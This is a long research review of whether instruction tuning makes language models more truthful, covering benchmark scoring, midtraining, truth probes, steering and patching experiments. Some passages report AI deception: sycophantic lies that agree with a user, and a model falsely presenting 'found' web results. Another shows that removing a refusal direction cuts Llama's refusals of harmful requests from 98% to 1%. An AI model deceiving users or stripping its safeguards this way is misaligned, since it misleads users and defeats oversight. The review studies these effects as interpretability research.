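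Part of that 83% probably reflects ordinary knowledge. Anyone who knows that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis can reject the option that claims it does, without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model need not use such shortcuts when it can see the question. Their result is stronger evidence that the options differ in detectable ways than that models have relied on those differences in ordinary testing. But if tuning makes a model better at using such shortcuts, a multiple-choice test will overstate how much more truthful it has become.

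### Marking free answers

Letting models write their own answers avoids these problems, but someone has to mark them. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the program, multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for problems it could not solve unaided. When DeepSeek's V3 model marked written answers, its agreement with the program was 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. Answers to questions about misconceptions are harder to mark this way because one question can have many true answers.

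Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as their automatic judge, using about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had rated. The judge agreed with people on 96% of GPT-3's answers to the QA prompt. On the blog-post prompt, which produced a different style of answer, agreement fell to 80%, and the judge rated 40.5% of answers true, compared with 35.7% for people. So the judge's error depended on the prompt as well as the model.

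InstructGPT's style made its answers harder to score accurately. Evans and colleagues think the judge overrated their truthfulness because answers with caveats tended to be true in its training data. InstructGPT often wrote that it was difficult to say definitively whether something was true because it depended on several factors. Such an answer is false if the factors don't explain the difficulty, but it resembles the careful answers that people had marked as true. The judge also overrated how informative the answers were, probably because they were long and mentioned concrete claims without necessarily asserting them.

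Human marking is also difficult. Anthropic's tuned model often offered to look up the answer and then presented what it had "found", although it had no web access. Evans and colleagues counted this as false only if the model also made a specific false claim, such as an invented quotation. That was reasonable, but it favoured the tuned model, because the earlier models did not have this habit.

Today's judges are far more capable, but a judge that is right 95% of the time can still distort a comparison if most of its mistakes favour one style. The way to catch this is to have people rate both models' answers, as was done for Llama 3 70B.

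### Base models that have already trained on chats

The comparison also assumes that the base model has had no instruction training, which is often no longer true. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), midtraining data is more specialised than general pretraining text and often includes text formatted as instructions.

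*Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such mixture in unusual detail. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Base on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data. About 6% was instruction data, with 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, and 1.1 billion from the examples used to train an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. Another 8% was worked reasoning, much of it from other language models. The developers replaced the special chat tokens with blank lines, so the "base" model had trained on more than a million assistant-style examples without the chat template.

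More than one developer has included instruction data in pretraining. The midtraining mixture for the previous model, OLMo 2, contained 17 billion tokens of Flan data, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports that Tencent moved a substantial portion of its instruction data into the last stage of pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrained small models from the start on pairs of instructions and answers.

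When developers don't publish their training data, a model's behaviour can give some evidence of what it contains. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models mathematics questions with no template and counted how often they answered instead of continuing the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) suggests that Qwen2.5's base models can follow instructions because their pretraining included synthetic data. OpenAI's davinci-002 is a safer choice because it is older, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats it as relatively clean for the same reason.

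If the base model has already learned from assistant answers in midtraining, comparing it with the tuned version understates what instruction data does. This earlier training also makes it harder to test whether tuning merely changes which writer the model simulates. If a well-chosen prompt gets a recent base model to answer like its tuned version, the base model may be imitating careful writers from the web or those assistant answers.

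### Separating the weights from the format

A two-by-two experiment can separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Researchers run both models with both prompts and score all four combinations in the same way. Here are some invented percentages of true and informative answers:

| | Plain prompt | Chat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 30 | 40 |
| Tuned weights | 54 | 70 |

Studies usually compare the base model with a plain prompt to the tuned model with a chat prompt, and in this example the gap is 40 points. Changing only the weights adds 24 points with the plain prompt and 30 with the chat prompt, an average of 27. Changing only the prompt adds 10 points for the base model and 16 for the tuned one, an average of 13. So about a third of the apparent effect of tuning here comes from the prompt.

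The chat prompt raises the tuned model's score by six points more than the base model's. This could be because tuning made some of the model's truthfulness depend on answering in the assistant's turn. If so, part of the improvement would disappear when people used the model in another format.

The method fails if the base model can't process the chat prompt. Suppose the base model produces gibberish and scores 0 instead of 40. The average effect of the weights rises to 47 points, and the average effect of the chat prompt becomes −7, even though the chat prompt improves the tuned model's score. To avoid this, researchers can write the chat prompt in ordinary text, with the words "User" and "Assistant" in place of special tokens, and test the tuned model with its real template as an extra condition.

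### Controls for a sound comparison

The two models should come from the same pretraining run, and the developer should have published what went into it, including any midtraining. Ideally, researchers would also test a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added.

Both models should get the same questions, examples and system instructions, in several wordings. The best format for one model may work poorly for the other, so the results should include each model's best score as well as its score on every shared prompt. The prompts should contain no debunked myths, unless the aim is to measure their effect. Researchers should also count how often each model tries to answer, so that they don't mistake a failure to answer for a false belief.

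Free answers, marked separately for truth and informativeness, are the better main test. People should also mark a sample from all four combinations of model and prompt, without knowing which combination produced each answer, to check whether an automatic judge favours one of them. If the test is multiple choice, researchers should report how much probability the model gave to the permitted answers and how well a solver does when it sees only the answers and not the questions.

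## Does tuning change what a model represents as true?

Tuning apparently doesn't change much about which simple facts a model represents as true. A probe trained on a base model usually works about as well on the tuned version, and adding the base model's truth direction to the tuned model's activations can flip its answers. Tuning seems to change how the truth direction relates to other cases, such as answers that a model has changed to agree with a user. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of base and tuned models using the same probes on popular misconceptions.

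### Where a model stores a fact

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with two kinds of tuned model, one that has only been instruction-tuned and the developer's final release. It mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B and repeats most of the tests on Mistral 7B.

The first experiment used causal tracing, which finds the internal states that carry a fact. It used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model read four worked examples, then one statement followed by "This statement is:", and predicted TRUE or FALSE.

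The researchers run the model on the true statement and save its activations, then do the same with the false one. They then run the false statement again, but replace the activation at a single layer $l$ and token $i$ with the one saved from the true statement. The result of each swap is

$$M_i^l = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the swap pushes the model towards TRUE, that spot carries information about the fact. Du and colleagues repeated this for every layer and token to produce a map, then averaged the maps over many pairs (238 for the statements about cities).

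The base and tuned maps were almost the same. In both, the swaps mattered at the subject (Paris), the object (France) and the last token. For Llama, the maps of the base model and the final release had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, one of which came from instruction-tuning data. For the version with only instruction tuning, the lowest correlation was 0.979. The one large exception was an instruction-tuned Mistral on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so the swaps could change little.

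These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps, so the maps show only the stronger effects. More importantly, a map shows where a fact is stored, not what the fact is. If tuning taught a model that falling pennies are harmless, the model could store the new fact in the same place as the old one, and the map would look the same.

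Swapping activations between the two models tests the content more directly. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse swap often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and also develops new ones. They present these results as heat maps without a success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the swaps failed.

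### The truth direction before and after tuning

To find a truth direction, Du and colleagues took the average activation for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the activation at the last token of statement $s$, taken from layer 12 of Llama's 32. The probe then scores a new statement as $\sigma(h \cdot t)$. They computed $t$ from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so the probe tested on cities had not seen any statements about cities. The percentages correct for the base model and the final release of Llama were:

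| Test set | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Across the six sets, the base probe averaged 93.2% on the tuned model and the tuned model's own probe averaged 92.7%. The largest loss from using the base probe was 2.3 points. Results for Mistral were similar.

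On statements about cities, the base probe was also 15 points more accurate with the tuned model's activations than with the base model's. Tuning may have made true and false statements about cities easier to separate. But the probe's formula fixes its cutoff, so accuracy would also rise if tuning only shifted both groups so that the cutoff divided them better.

Laubrock avoided this problem by training a separate probe on each model and measuring performance with $d'$, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For statements about varied facts, the probes' average $d'$ was 2.06 in six base models and 2.02 in their final tuned versions. The probes improved in three model families and got worse in three, so tuning did not consistently make truth easier for probes to detect. The similar averages are equally consistent with tuning teaching models to report what they represent and with tuning only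 changing which writer they simulate.

Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's answers. Du and colleagues added $t$ to the activations, or subtracted it, and measured how far the answers moved. For false statements, their score was

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ before steering and $\tilde{P}$ is the average afterwards. For example, a change from −0.9 to 0.8 would score about 0.89, and 1 would mean that steering had made the model certain that every false statement was true.

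On the cities set, the tuned Llama scored 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.88 with its own. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on each of the six sets. Before steering, the tuned model labeled "The city of Paris is in China" false with certainty. Adding the base model's direction raised the probability of TRUE to 94%.

This result adds to the probe result because a direction good for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this in three instruction-tuned models. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer than the best probes to the difference in means, the kind of direction Du and colleagues used.

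The truth direction transfers better at some tokens and depths than at others. Laubrock also moved probes between base and tuned models, mainly using texts written by either a person or an AI. At the text's own tokens, the average loss in $d'$ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For the other judgments, which included the truth of statements, it was usually 0.5 to 1.1.

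Du and colleagues read activations at the end of the statement, in a layer about a third of the way through the model, where we expect a probe to transfer well. Their result is therefore good evidence that tuning preserves the early encoding of simple facts, but it does not show what happens closer to the answer.

### Refusal changes more

Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal. They computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had little in common with those of the tuned models.

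The final release of Llama refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations reduced this to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction reduced it to 95%. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, compared with 8% when the base model's direction was added. Applying a base model's direction to the tuned model can therefore fail when tuning has changed the behaviour, so the method's success with truth was not inevitable.

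However, the contrast isn't clear-cut. In a small Qwen model, removing the base model's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the tuned model's own direction, which cut them to 4%. Du and colleagues also used different prompt formats in the refusal tests, with official chat templates for the tuned models and a plain "User" and "Assistant" format for the Llama base model. Changing the prompt can change a direction even when the weights stay the same. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct made truth directions for simple factual recall almost perpendicular to the original ones in early and middle layers. Some of the difference in refusal directions may therefore come from the templates.

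Tuning may also change refusal without changing how a model recognises a harmful request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested safety probes from four base models on their instruction-tuned successors. The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, even though the successors' own safety directions had rotated. Successful transfer therefore shows only that the old direction still separates the examples, not that the model's own direction stayed the same.

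### Probes for lies that please the user

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on ordinary truths can detect when a model gives a false answer to agree with a user. The ordinary truths included definitions, facts about the world, logical statements and facts about fiction, such as "Peter Pan can fly."

The researchers built examples of what they call sycophantic lying by first asking a model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. They treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest example that had the same question and biography, but in which the user favoured the model's original answer and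 the model kept it. They used only examples where the model was confident or, in a second version, where its first answer was correct. Both filters gave similar results.

They scored the probes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen honest answer a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{honest}} > \text{score}_{\text{lie}})$$

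A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like $d'$, AUROC doesn't depend on where the probe sets its threshold.

Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A score of 0.74 means that the probe would correctly rank about 74 of 100 random pairs of an honest answer and a lie. Even the base result is weak, since probes usually scored above 0.95 on the kind of example they were trained on.

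The chat models still distinguished truth from lies. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lies together, it detected sycophantic lies well in the 70B chat model. This check is important because a probe's failure does not by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues. That study recommends testing one fixed direction across conditions and reporting the results beside those from probes refitted to each condition.

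The drop is less certain in other models. In two sizes of Qwen 2.5, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues used much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. They don't report whether the base models generated their own lies or were given lies from the chat models. If the base models were given the chat models' answers, part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.62 could come from that rather than from tuning.

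Some of these answers may also not be lies. A physics professor's statement that the answer is D is some evidence that D is correct. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that even base models defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. If the professor's opinion changes what the model represents as true, a good truth probe should not flag the new answer as false, and a low AUROC would be the correct result. The probe trained on all the examples could still separate the two groups by detecting that the user disagrees with the model's original answer.

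### How both findings can be true

Du and colleagues compared the truth direction in one model with that in another. Ying and colleagues looked at how well the direction for ordinary truths lines up with a different distinction inside each model. Tuning can change this alignment while preserving the direction.

Let $t$ be the direction for ordinary truths, and let $s$ be the average activation for honest answers minus the average for sycophantic ones. A probe along $t$ detects sycophancy better when $t \cdot s$ is larger relative to the spread of the activations. Suppose, for illustration, that $t$ points north in both the base and tuned models. If $s$ points northeast in the base model, the probe detects part of the difference between honest and sycophantic answers. If tuning turns $s$ almost due east, the probe detects very little of that difference, although it works as well as before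 on plain facts. A new probe trained on sycophantic answers could still detect the difference along the east direction.

Measurements by Ying and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared probes for ordinary truths with probes for sycophancy, using a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary. In the Llama models, the two kinds of probe were less similar after tuning than before.

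Something similar happened with negation, but there tuning brought the two distinctions closer together. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base models, the probes tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. They apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". Probes trained the same way on the instruction-tuned models scored +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus.

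But the base models already contained this information, since probes trained directly on negated statements could detect it there. None of the six datasets Du and colleagues used to test probe transfer was built from negated statements, so their test would have missed this change.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. In a misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B, false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from "false" to "true" on the probe's scale, compared with 0.05 after persona training. The misaligned model's truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original model's, where 1 would mean they were identical. Both models had already been through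 ordinary tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what that tuning did, but it does suggest that truth probes can detect a substantial change in what a model represents as true.

### Simple facts are not misconceptions

Most of this evidence concerns statements that few people get wrong. Many come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which provides simple true and false sentences about cities, translations and numbers. Du and colleagues' set of scientific facts includes the false statement "Cacti store water in their ears." This is not a common belief, so a base model is unlikely to repeat it as one.

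For statements like these, what is true and what people believe are almost the same, so a probe could score well by tracking popular belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises this possibility and acknowledges that a model's "beliefs" are hard to separate from commonly held ones. If the direction that survives tuning represents popular belief, its survival is little evidence about whether the base model represented the truth about the penny.

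Simple word patterns are a less likely explanation for the probes' accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of similar statements, not a model's activations. These classifiers scored 50%, which is chance, when trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated Spanish translations. Published probes had scored 96% and 99% on the same test. The probes were clearly detecting more than the wording, but a probe that detected popular belief rather than truth would also get these answers right.

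*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA's questions and answers, which cover real misconceptions. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, a small component within a layer. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but a sizeable share did well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) repeated the setup on Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, but did not run the same test on the base model.

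*Representation Engineering* (2023) reports that reading truthfulness from a model's internal states worked better on TruthfulQA than the standard method of scoring its answers, especially in larger models. This suggests that the models represented some truths that their answers did not express. But Namjoo and colleagues showed that a probe can also learn the typical wording of TruthfulQA's true answers.

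The closest thing to a comparison of base and tuned models on misconceptions is a steering experiment. *ConTrans* (2024) took an honesty direction from the small instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 and transferred it to the base and tuned versions of two larger models. This improved their truthfulness on TruthfulQA, so a shared direction can affect both kinds of model. But steering changes a model's activations, so the improvement does not establish whether a base model already represented the right answer to a particular question, or whether tuning changed that representation.

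A direct test would separate truth from popularity. Researchers could write four groups of statements with similar wording: popular truths, unpopular truths, popular falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. They would train a probe on the base model using ordinary facts, then apply it unchanged to all four groups in both the base and tuned models. They would also train new probes on each model, since the original probe can miss information that a model still contains.

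If the base model's probe classified "A penny dropped from the Empire State Building can kill you" as false, tuning would only have to change how the model used what it already represented. If the probe classified the statement as true before tuning and false afterward, and the new probes agreed, tuning would have changed the representation itself. If the probe still classified it as true after tuning, even though the tuned model correctly answered that the penny is harmless, the probe would probably be tracking popular belief.

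## Does tuning change how represented truth reaches the answer?

Tuning can change how a model uses what it represents, but the change doesn't always make its answers more accurate. In Laubrock's experiments, several base models misjudged negated statements that a probe could classify perfectly, and tuning corrected nearly all of their answers. But tuned models did worse on average than base models at telling human writing from AI writing. Whether tuning makes answers more or less accurate seems to depend on what the tuning examples teach.

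### Scoring probes and answers on one scale

Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions "Is the following statement true or false?", with the same plain prompt for both. The replies were scored with $d'$, which measures how well a model separates true statements from false ones, regardless of how often it replies "true" overall. For example, a model that replies "true" to 69% of true statements and 31% of false ones has $d' = 0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$, because those shares correspond to points 0.5 standard deviations above and below the mean of a normal curve. A model that replies "true" to 98% of true statements and 84% of false ones also has a $d'$ of about 1, because those shares correspond to points about 2 and 1 standard deviations above the mean. Its accuracy is only 57%, compared with 69% for the first model, because it replies "true" too often.

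Counting replies tells us little about a model that almost always replies "false". Laubrock therefore used the model's graded preference for each statement, which is the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False". AUROC is then the chance that a random true statement gets a stronger preference for "True" than a random false one, and

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

A $d'$ of 1 means that the model orders about 76 of 100 random pairs correctly. Each of Laubrock's sets has 748 pairs of statements, which limits the score to at most 4.54. A score of 4.54 means that all or nearly all pairs are in the right order.

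### Base models that misjudged "not"

"The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true, and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false. On statements like these, the $d'$ scores were:

| | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after instruction tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
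| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 base model ordered about 71 of 100 random pairs correctly, and the Apertus base model about 27, which is worse than guessing. After instruction tuning, OLMo 2 ordered about 99 correctly and Apertus nearly all of them. The later stages, which include preference training, did not improve this further, so learning to imitate example answers was enough to produce the gain. Probe accuracy was at or near its maximum throughout.

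The Gemma results need more caution because the base models assigned "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a quarter of their total probability. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had no errors for tuning to fix, and tuning made OLMo 3 slightly worse. Laubrock suspects that their pretraining included text resembling instructions. That is true of OLMo 3, but OLMo 2's midtraining also included billions of tokens of instruction data, so such data doesn't fully explain the lack of errors.

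The prompt affected scores much more before tuning than after it. When Laubrock put the statement before the question, the base models' scores fell to −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, while the instruction-tuned versions still scored 3.42 and 4.54.

The base models probably ignored "not" and judged whether the city and country belonged together, as did probes trained on their plain statements. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers matched those probes on each statement.

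### What a perfect probe score shows

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but misread it. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe trained only on this set could therefore classify every statement correctly by detecting whether they match and reversing the result. It would score 4.54 even if the model had ignored "not".

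So the base models clearly represented the geographic facts, but may not have combined them with the negation. A single probe trained on plain and negated statements together would be a better test, because it could not succeed by always reversing the result. If the base models had not combined the two, tuning taught them to work out how "not" changes whether a statement is true, as well as to connect that judgement to the answer.

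Laubrock's other set of statements, about varied facts, avoids this problem because it contains no negation. On these statements, the probes' average $d'$ was about 2 both before and after tuning, while the answers' average rose from 1.53 to 1.68. Out of 100 random pairs, the answers were correct on about 86 before tuning and 88 after, while the probes stayed near 93. Most of the answers' small gain came from the two Gemma models, and the answers of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 got worse.

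The probes were trained on labelled statements, so part of the remaining gap may not be truth that the model failed to express. For simple facts, these models mostly answered according to what they represented even before tuning. Their errors on simple facts came largely from facts they didn't represent clearly, which a better readout can't fix.

Neither set contains popular misconceptions, so we can't assume that the large gains on TruthfulQA came from the kind of repair Laubrock found for negation.

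### A misplaced threshold

A model can also rank statements correctly and still give wrong answers if its threshold for choosing between two replies is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small tuned model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each one followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model replied "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

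The model's probabilities were much more informative. In 89% of random pairs, the model favored "YES" more strongly for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one, and a probe ordered 96% of pairs correctly. Moving the threshold for answering "YES" by a fixed amount raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because they also moved the threshold. In a larger version with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the model's probabilities at ordering pairs by less than one percentage point.

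Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore available without a probe. Tuning did not cause the 0.6B model to reply "YES" almost every time, since its base version did the same. The 4B base model had a well-placed threshold and was right 91% of the time.

Laubrock points out that a bad threshold cannot explain a $d'$ below zero, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the statements. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models also had a bad threshold, since they replied "False" to almost everything.

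Villuri and colleagues also found a reversed ranking, but only when they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model ranked only 3% of pairs correctly, and no choice of threshold could correct the ranking. But researchers who count only right and wrong replies could credit tuning with a new ability when it had just moved the threshold. They can check for this by choosing the best threshold for the base model before comparing it with the tuned one.

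### Where tuning made the repair

At each layer, a token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about a statement has to reach that token either directly or through the tokens in between. Laubrock used two methods to find where tuning changed this process. Both rely on the base and tuned models sharing an architecture and starting weights.

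Model stitching builds a hybrid from two models, with the lower layers of one and the upper layers of the other. Laubrock replaced more and more of the lower layers of the instruction-tuned Apertus with layers from the base model. On 300 pairs of negated statements, where the highest possible $d'$ is 4.15, the scores were:

| Layers from the base model | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| None | 4.15 |
| First 8 | 4.15 |
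| First 12 | 1.33 |
| First 16 | −0.94 |
| All 32 | −0.87 |

The repair depended on layers 9 to 16. The same was true of OLMo 2, which scored 3.76 when its first 8 layers were taken from the base model and 0.38 when its first 16 were. If tuning had only changed how the models phrase an answer, we would expect the important layers to be near the top.

Activation patching, the kind of swap between models that Du and colleagues also used, shows which tokens carry the repair. Laubrock overwrote the base model's activations at chosen tokens in a single layer with the tuned model's activations for the same prompt. The share of the repair that a patch transfers is

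$$\frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{base}}}{d'_{\text{tuned}} - d'_{\text{base}}}$$

On 100 pairs, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the instruction-tuned version 3.09. When the base model received the tuned model's activations for the statement at layer 12, it scored 2.59. The patch had transferred $(2.59 - 0.34)/(3.09 - 0.34)$, or 82%, of the repair, even though every later layer came from the base model. The percentages at nearby layers were:

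| Layer | Patch at the statement | Patch at the tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 82 | 37 |
| 14 | 67 | 52 |
| 16 | 33 | 97 |

In OLMo 2, most of the repair came at first from patching the statement, and in later layers from patching the instruction that followed it, which was to answer with one word. From layer 20 on, patching the statement had no effect.

In Apertus, by contrast, patching the statement never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while patching the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. Patching the statement transferred at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 12B, patching the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% of the repair a third of the way through the network. In all four models, patching the tokens after the statement transferred essentially all of the repair from about the middle of the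 network onward.

A patch at those later tokens also transfers any information from the statement that reached them in lower layers, so it locates the difference between the models at that depth but doesn't identify the computation that produced it. Hybrids can also behave in ways that neither model does. For example, the stitched OLMo 2 that scored 3.76 exceeded the fully tuned model's 3.20 on the same pairs.

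In OLMo 2, tuning changed more than the readout. It also changed the activations for the statement itself, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new activations correctly. This held even when the statement came before the question, so the effect did not depend on the model seeing the question first. Tuning had apparently improved how the model encodes negation. The Apertus results fit a changed readout more closely. Laubrock sees the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches format and style.

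### Old components with new weights

Tuning also affects which of two conflicting sources a model uses. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, put false sentences such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" in the prompts of three base models and their tuned versions. They then measured how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt instead of the true one it had learned. They also tried a longer passage that described Messi's supposed basketball career. The percentages of false answers were:

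| | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Long passage, base | Long passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a short false claim but barely changed how they responded to a detailed one. In some of the cases counted as resistance, the tuned models gave neither answer. Gemma did this on 48 of 870 prompts after tuning and on none before.

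The researchers scored each attention head by how strongly it pushed the model towards the answer in the prompt or the answer in memory. The most important heads were largely the same before and after tuning. In the Gemma base model, suppressing the five heads that pushed hardest towards the prompt's answer cut the rate of false answers by 83 percentage points. Suppressing five random heads from the later layers changed almost nothing.

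Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changed how much influence existing components had, rather than building new ones. Tuning can therefore plausibly make a model use a fact it already represents. But the effect was narrow. Models that had learned to rely on memory when a single bare sentence contradicted it still followed the text when the contradiction came with a few sentences of invented detail.

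### When tuning made the answers worse

If tuning taught models to generally report what they represent, their answers should improve on most subjects where a probe does well. Laubrock tested this by asking each model whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes separated human from AI writing well in every model, but the models' answers were often near chance or worse.

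Tuning lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The score fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. For example, Qwen3's score fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper articles. But only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried.

Authorship is a weaker example than a geographic fact of something a model represents as true but doesn't say. Simple classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the probes may have detected vocabulary that the model had never connected with authorship. A probe trained on the newspaper articles sorted the chat messages backwards. The activations contained useful clues, but probably not one unified judgement about who wrote the text.

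The tuning data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the instruction-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search could have missed unusually worded requests, and it can't show which examples fixed the negation errors.

Laubrock therefore ran an experiment. Several copies of the OLMo 2 base model trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some also got 1,994 news texts with a question about who wrote them. In one version the labels were correct, and in another they were random. The resulting $d'$ scores, averaged over three training runs, were:

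| Test texts | No authorship examples | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

About 2,000 correctly labeled examples were enough to make the model's answers far better on three kinds of text but worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. A new probe still separated the chat messages about as well as before, so the model had not lost the information about them. It had apparently learned to apply clues from news writing to chats, where they led to wrong answers. A news probe from the base model supports this explanation. Its scores for individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and almost none with those of models trained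 on random labels.

The experiment shows that a small set of examples can determine how a model uses what it represents, but it doesn't explain why OLMo 2's official tuning hurt its authorship judgements. Scores did not fall in the same way for the copies trained with no authorship examples. Those copies were trained on only 2% of the official conversations, with a method that adjusts far fewer weights.

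Tuning may sometimes impair the recall of plain facts too. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 on 100 questions about areas, while the tuned version scored 0.59. The tuned model was also tested with the base model's prompt, to check whether the prompt format explained the gap, and the paper concludes that the model had forgotten facts. Without a probe, though, we can't tell whether the facts were gone or the model had just stopped using them. The paper attributes the loss to the particular tuning run, not to instruction tuning in general.

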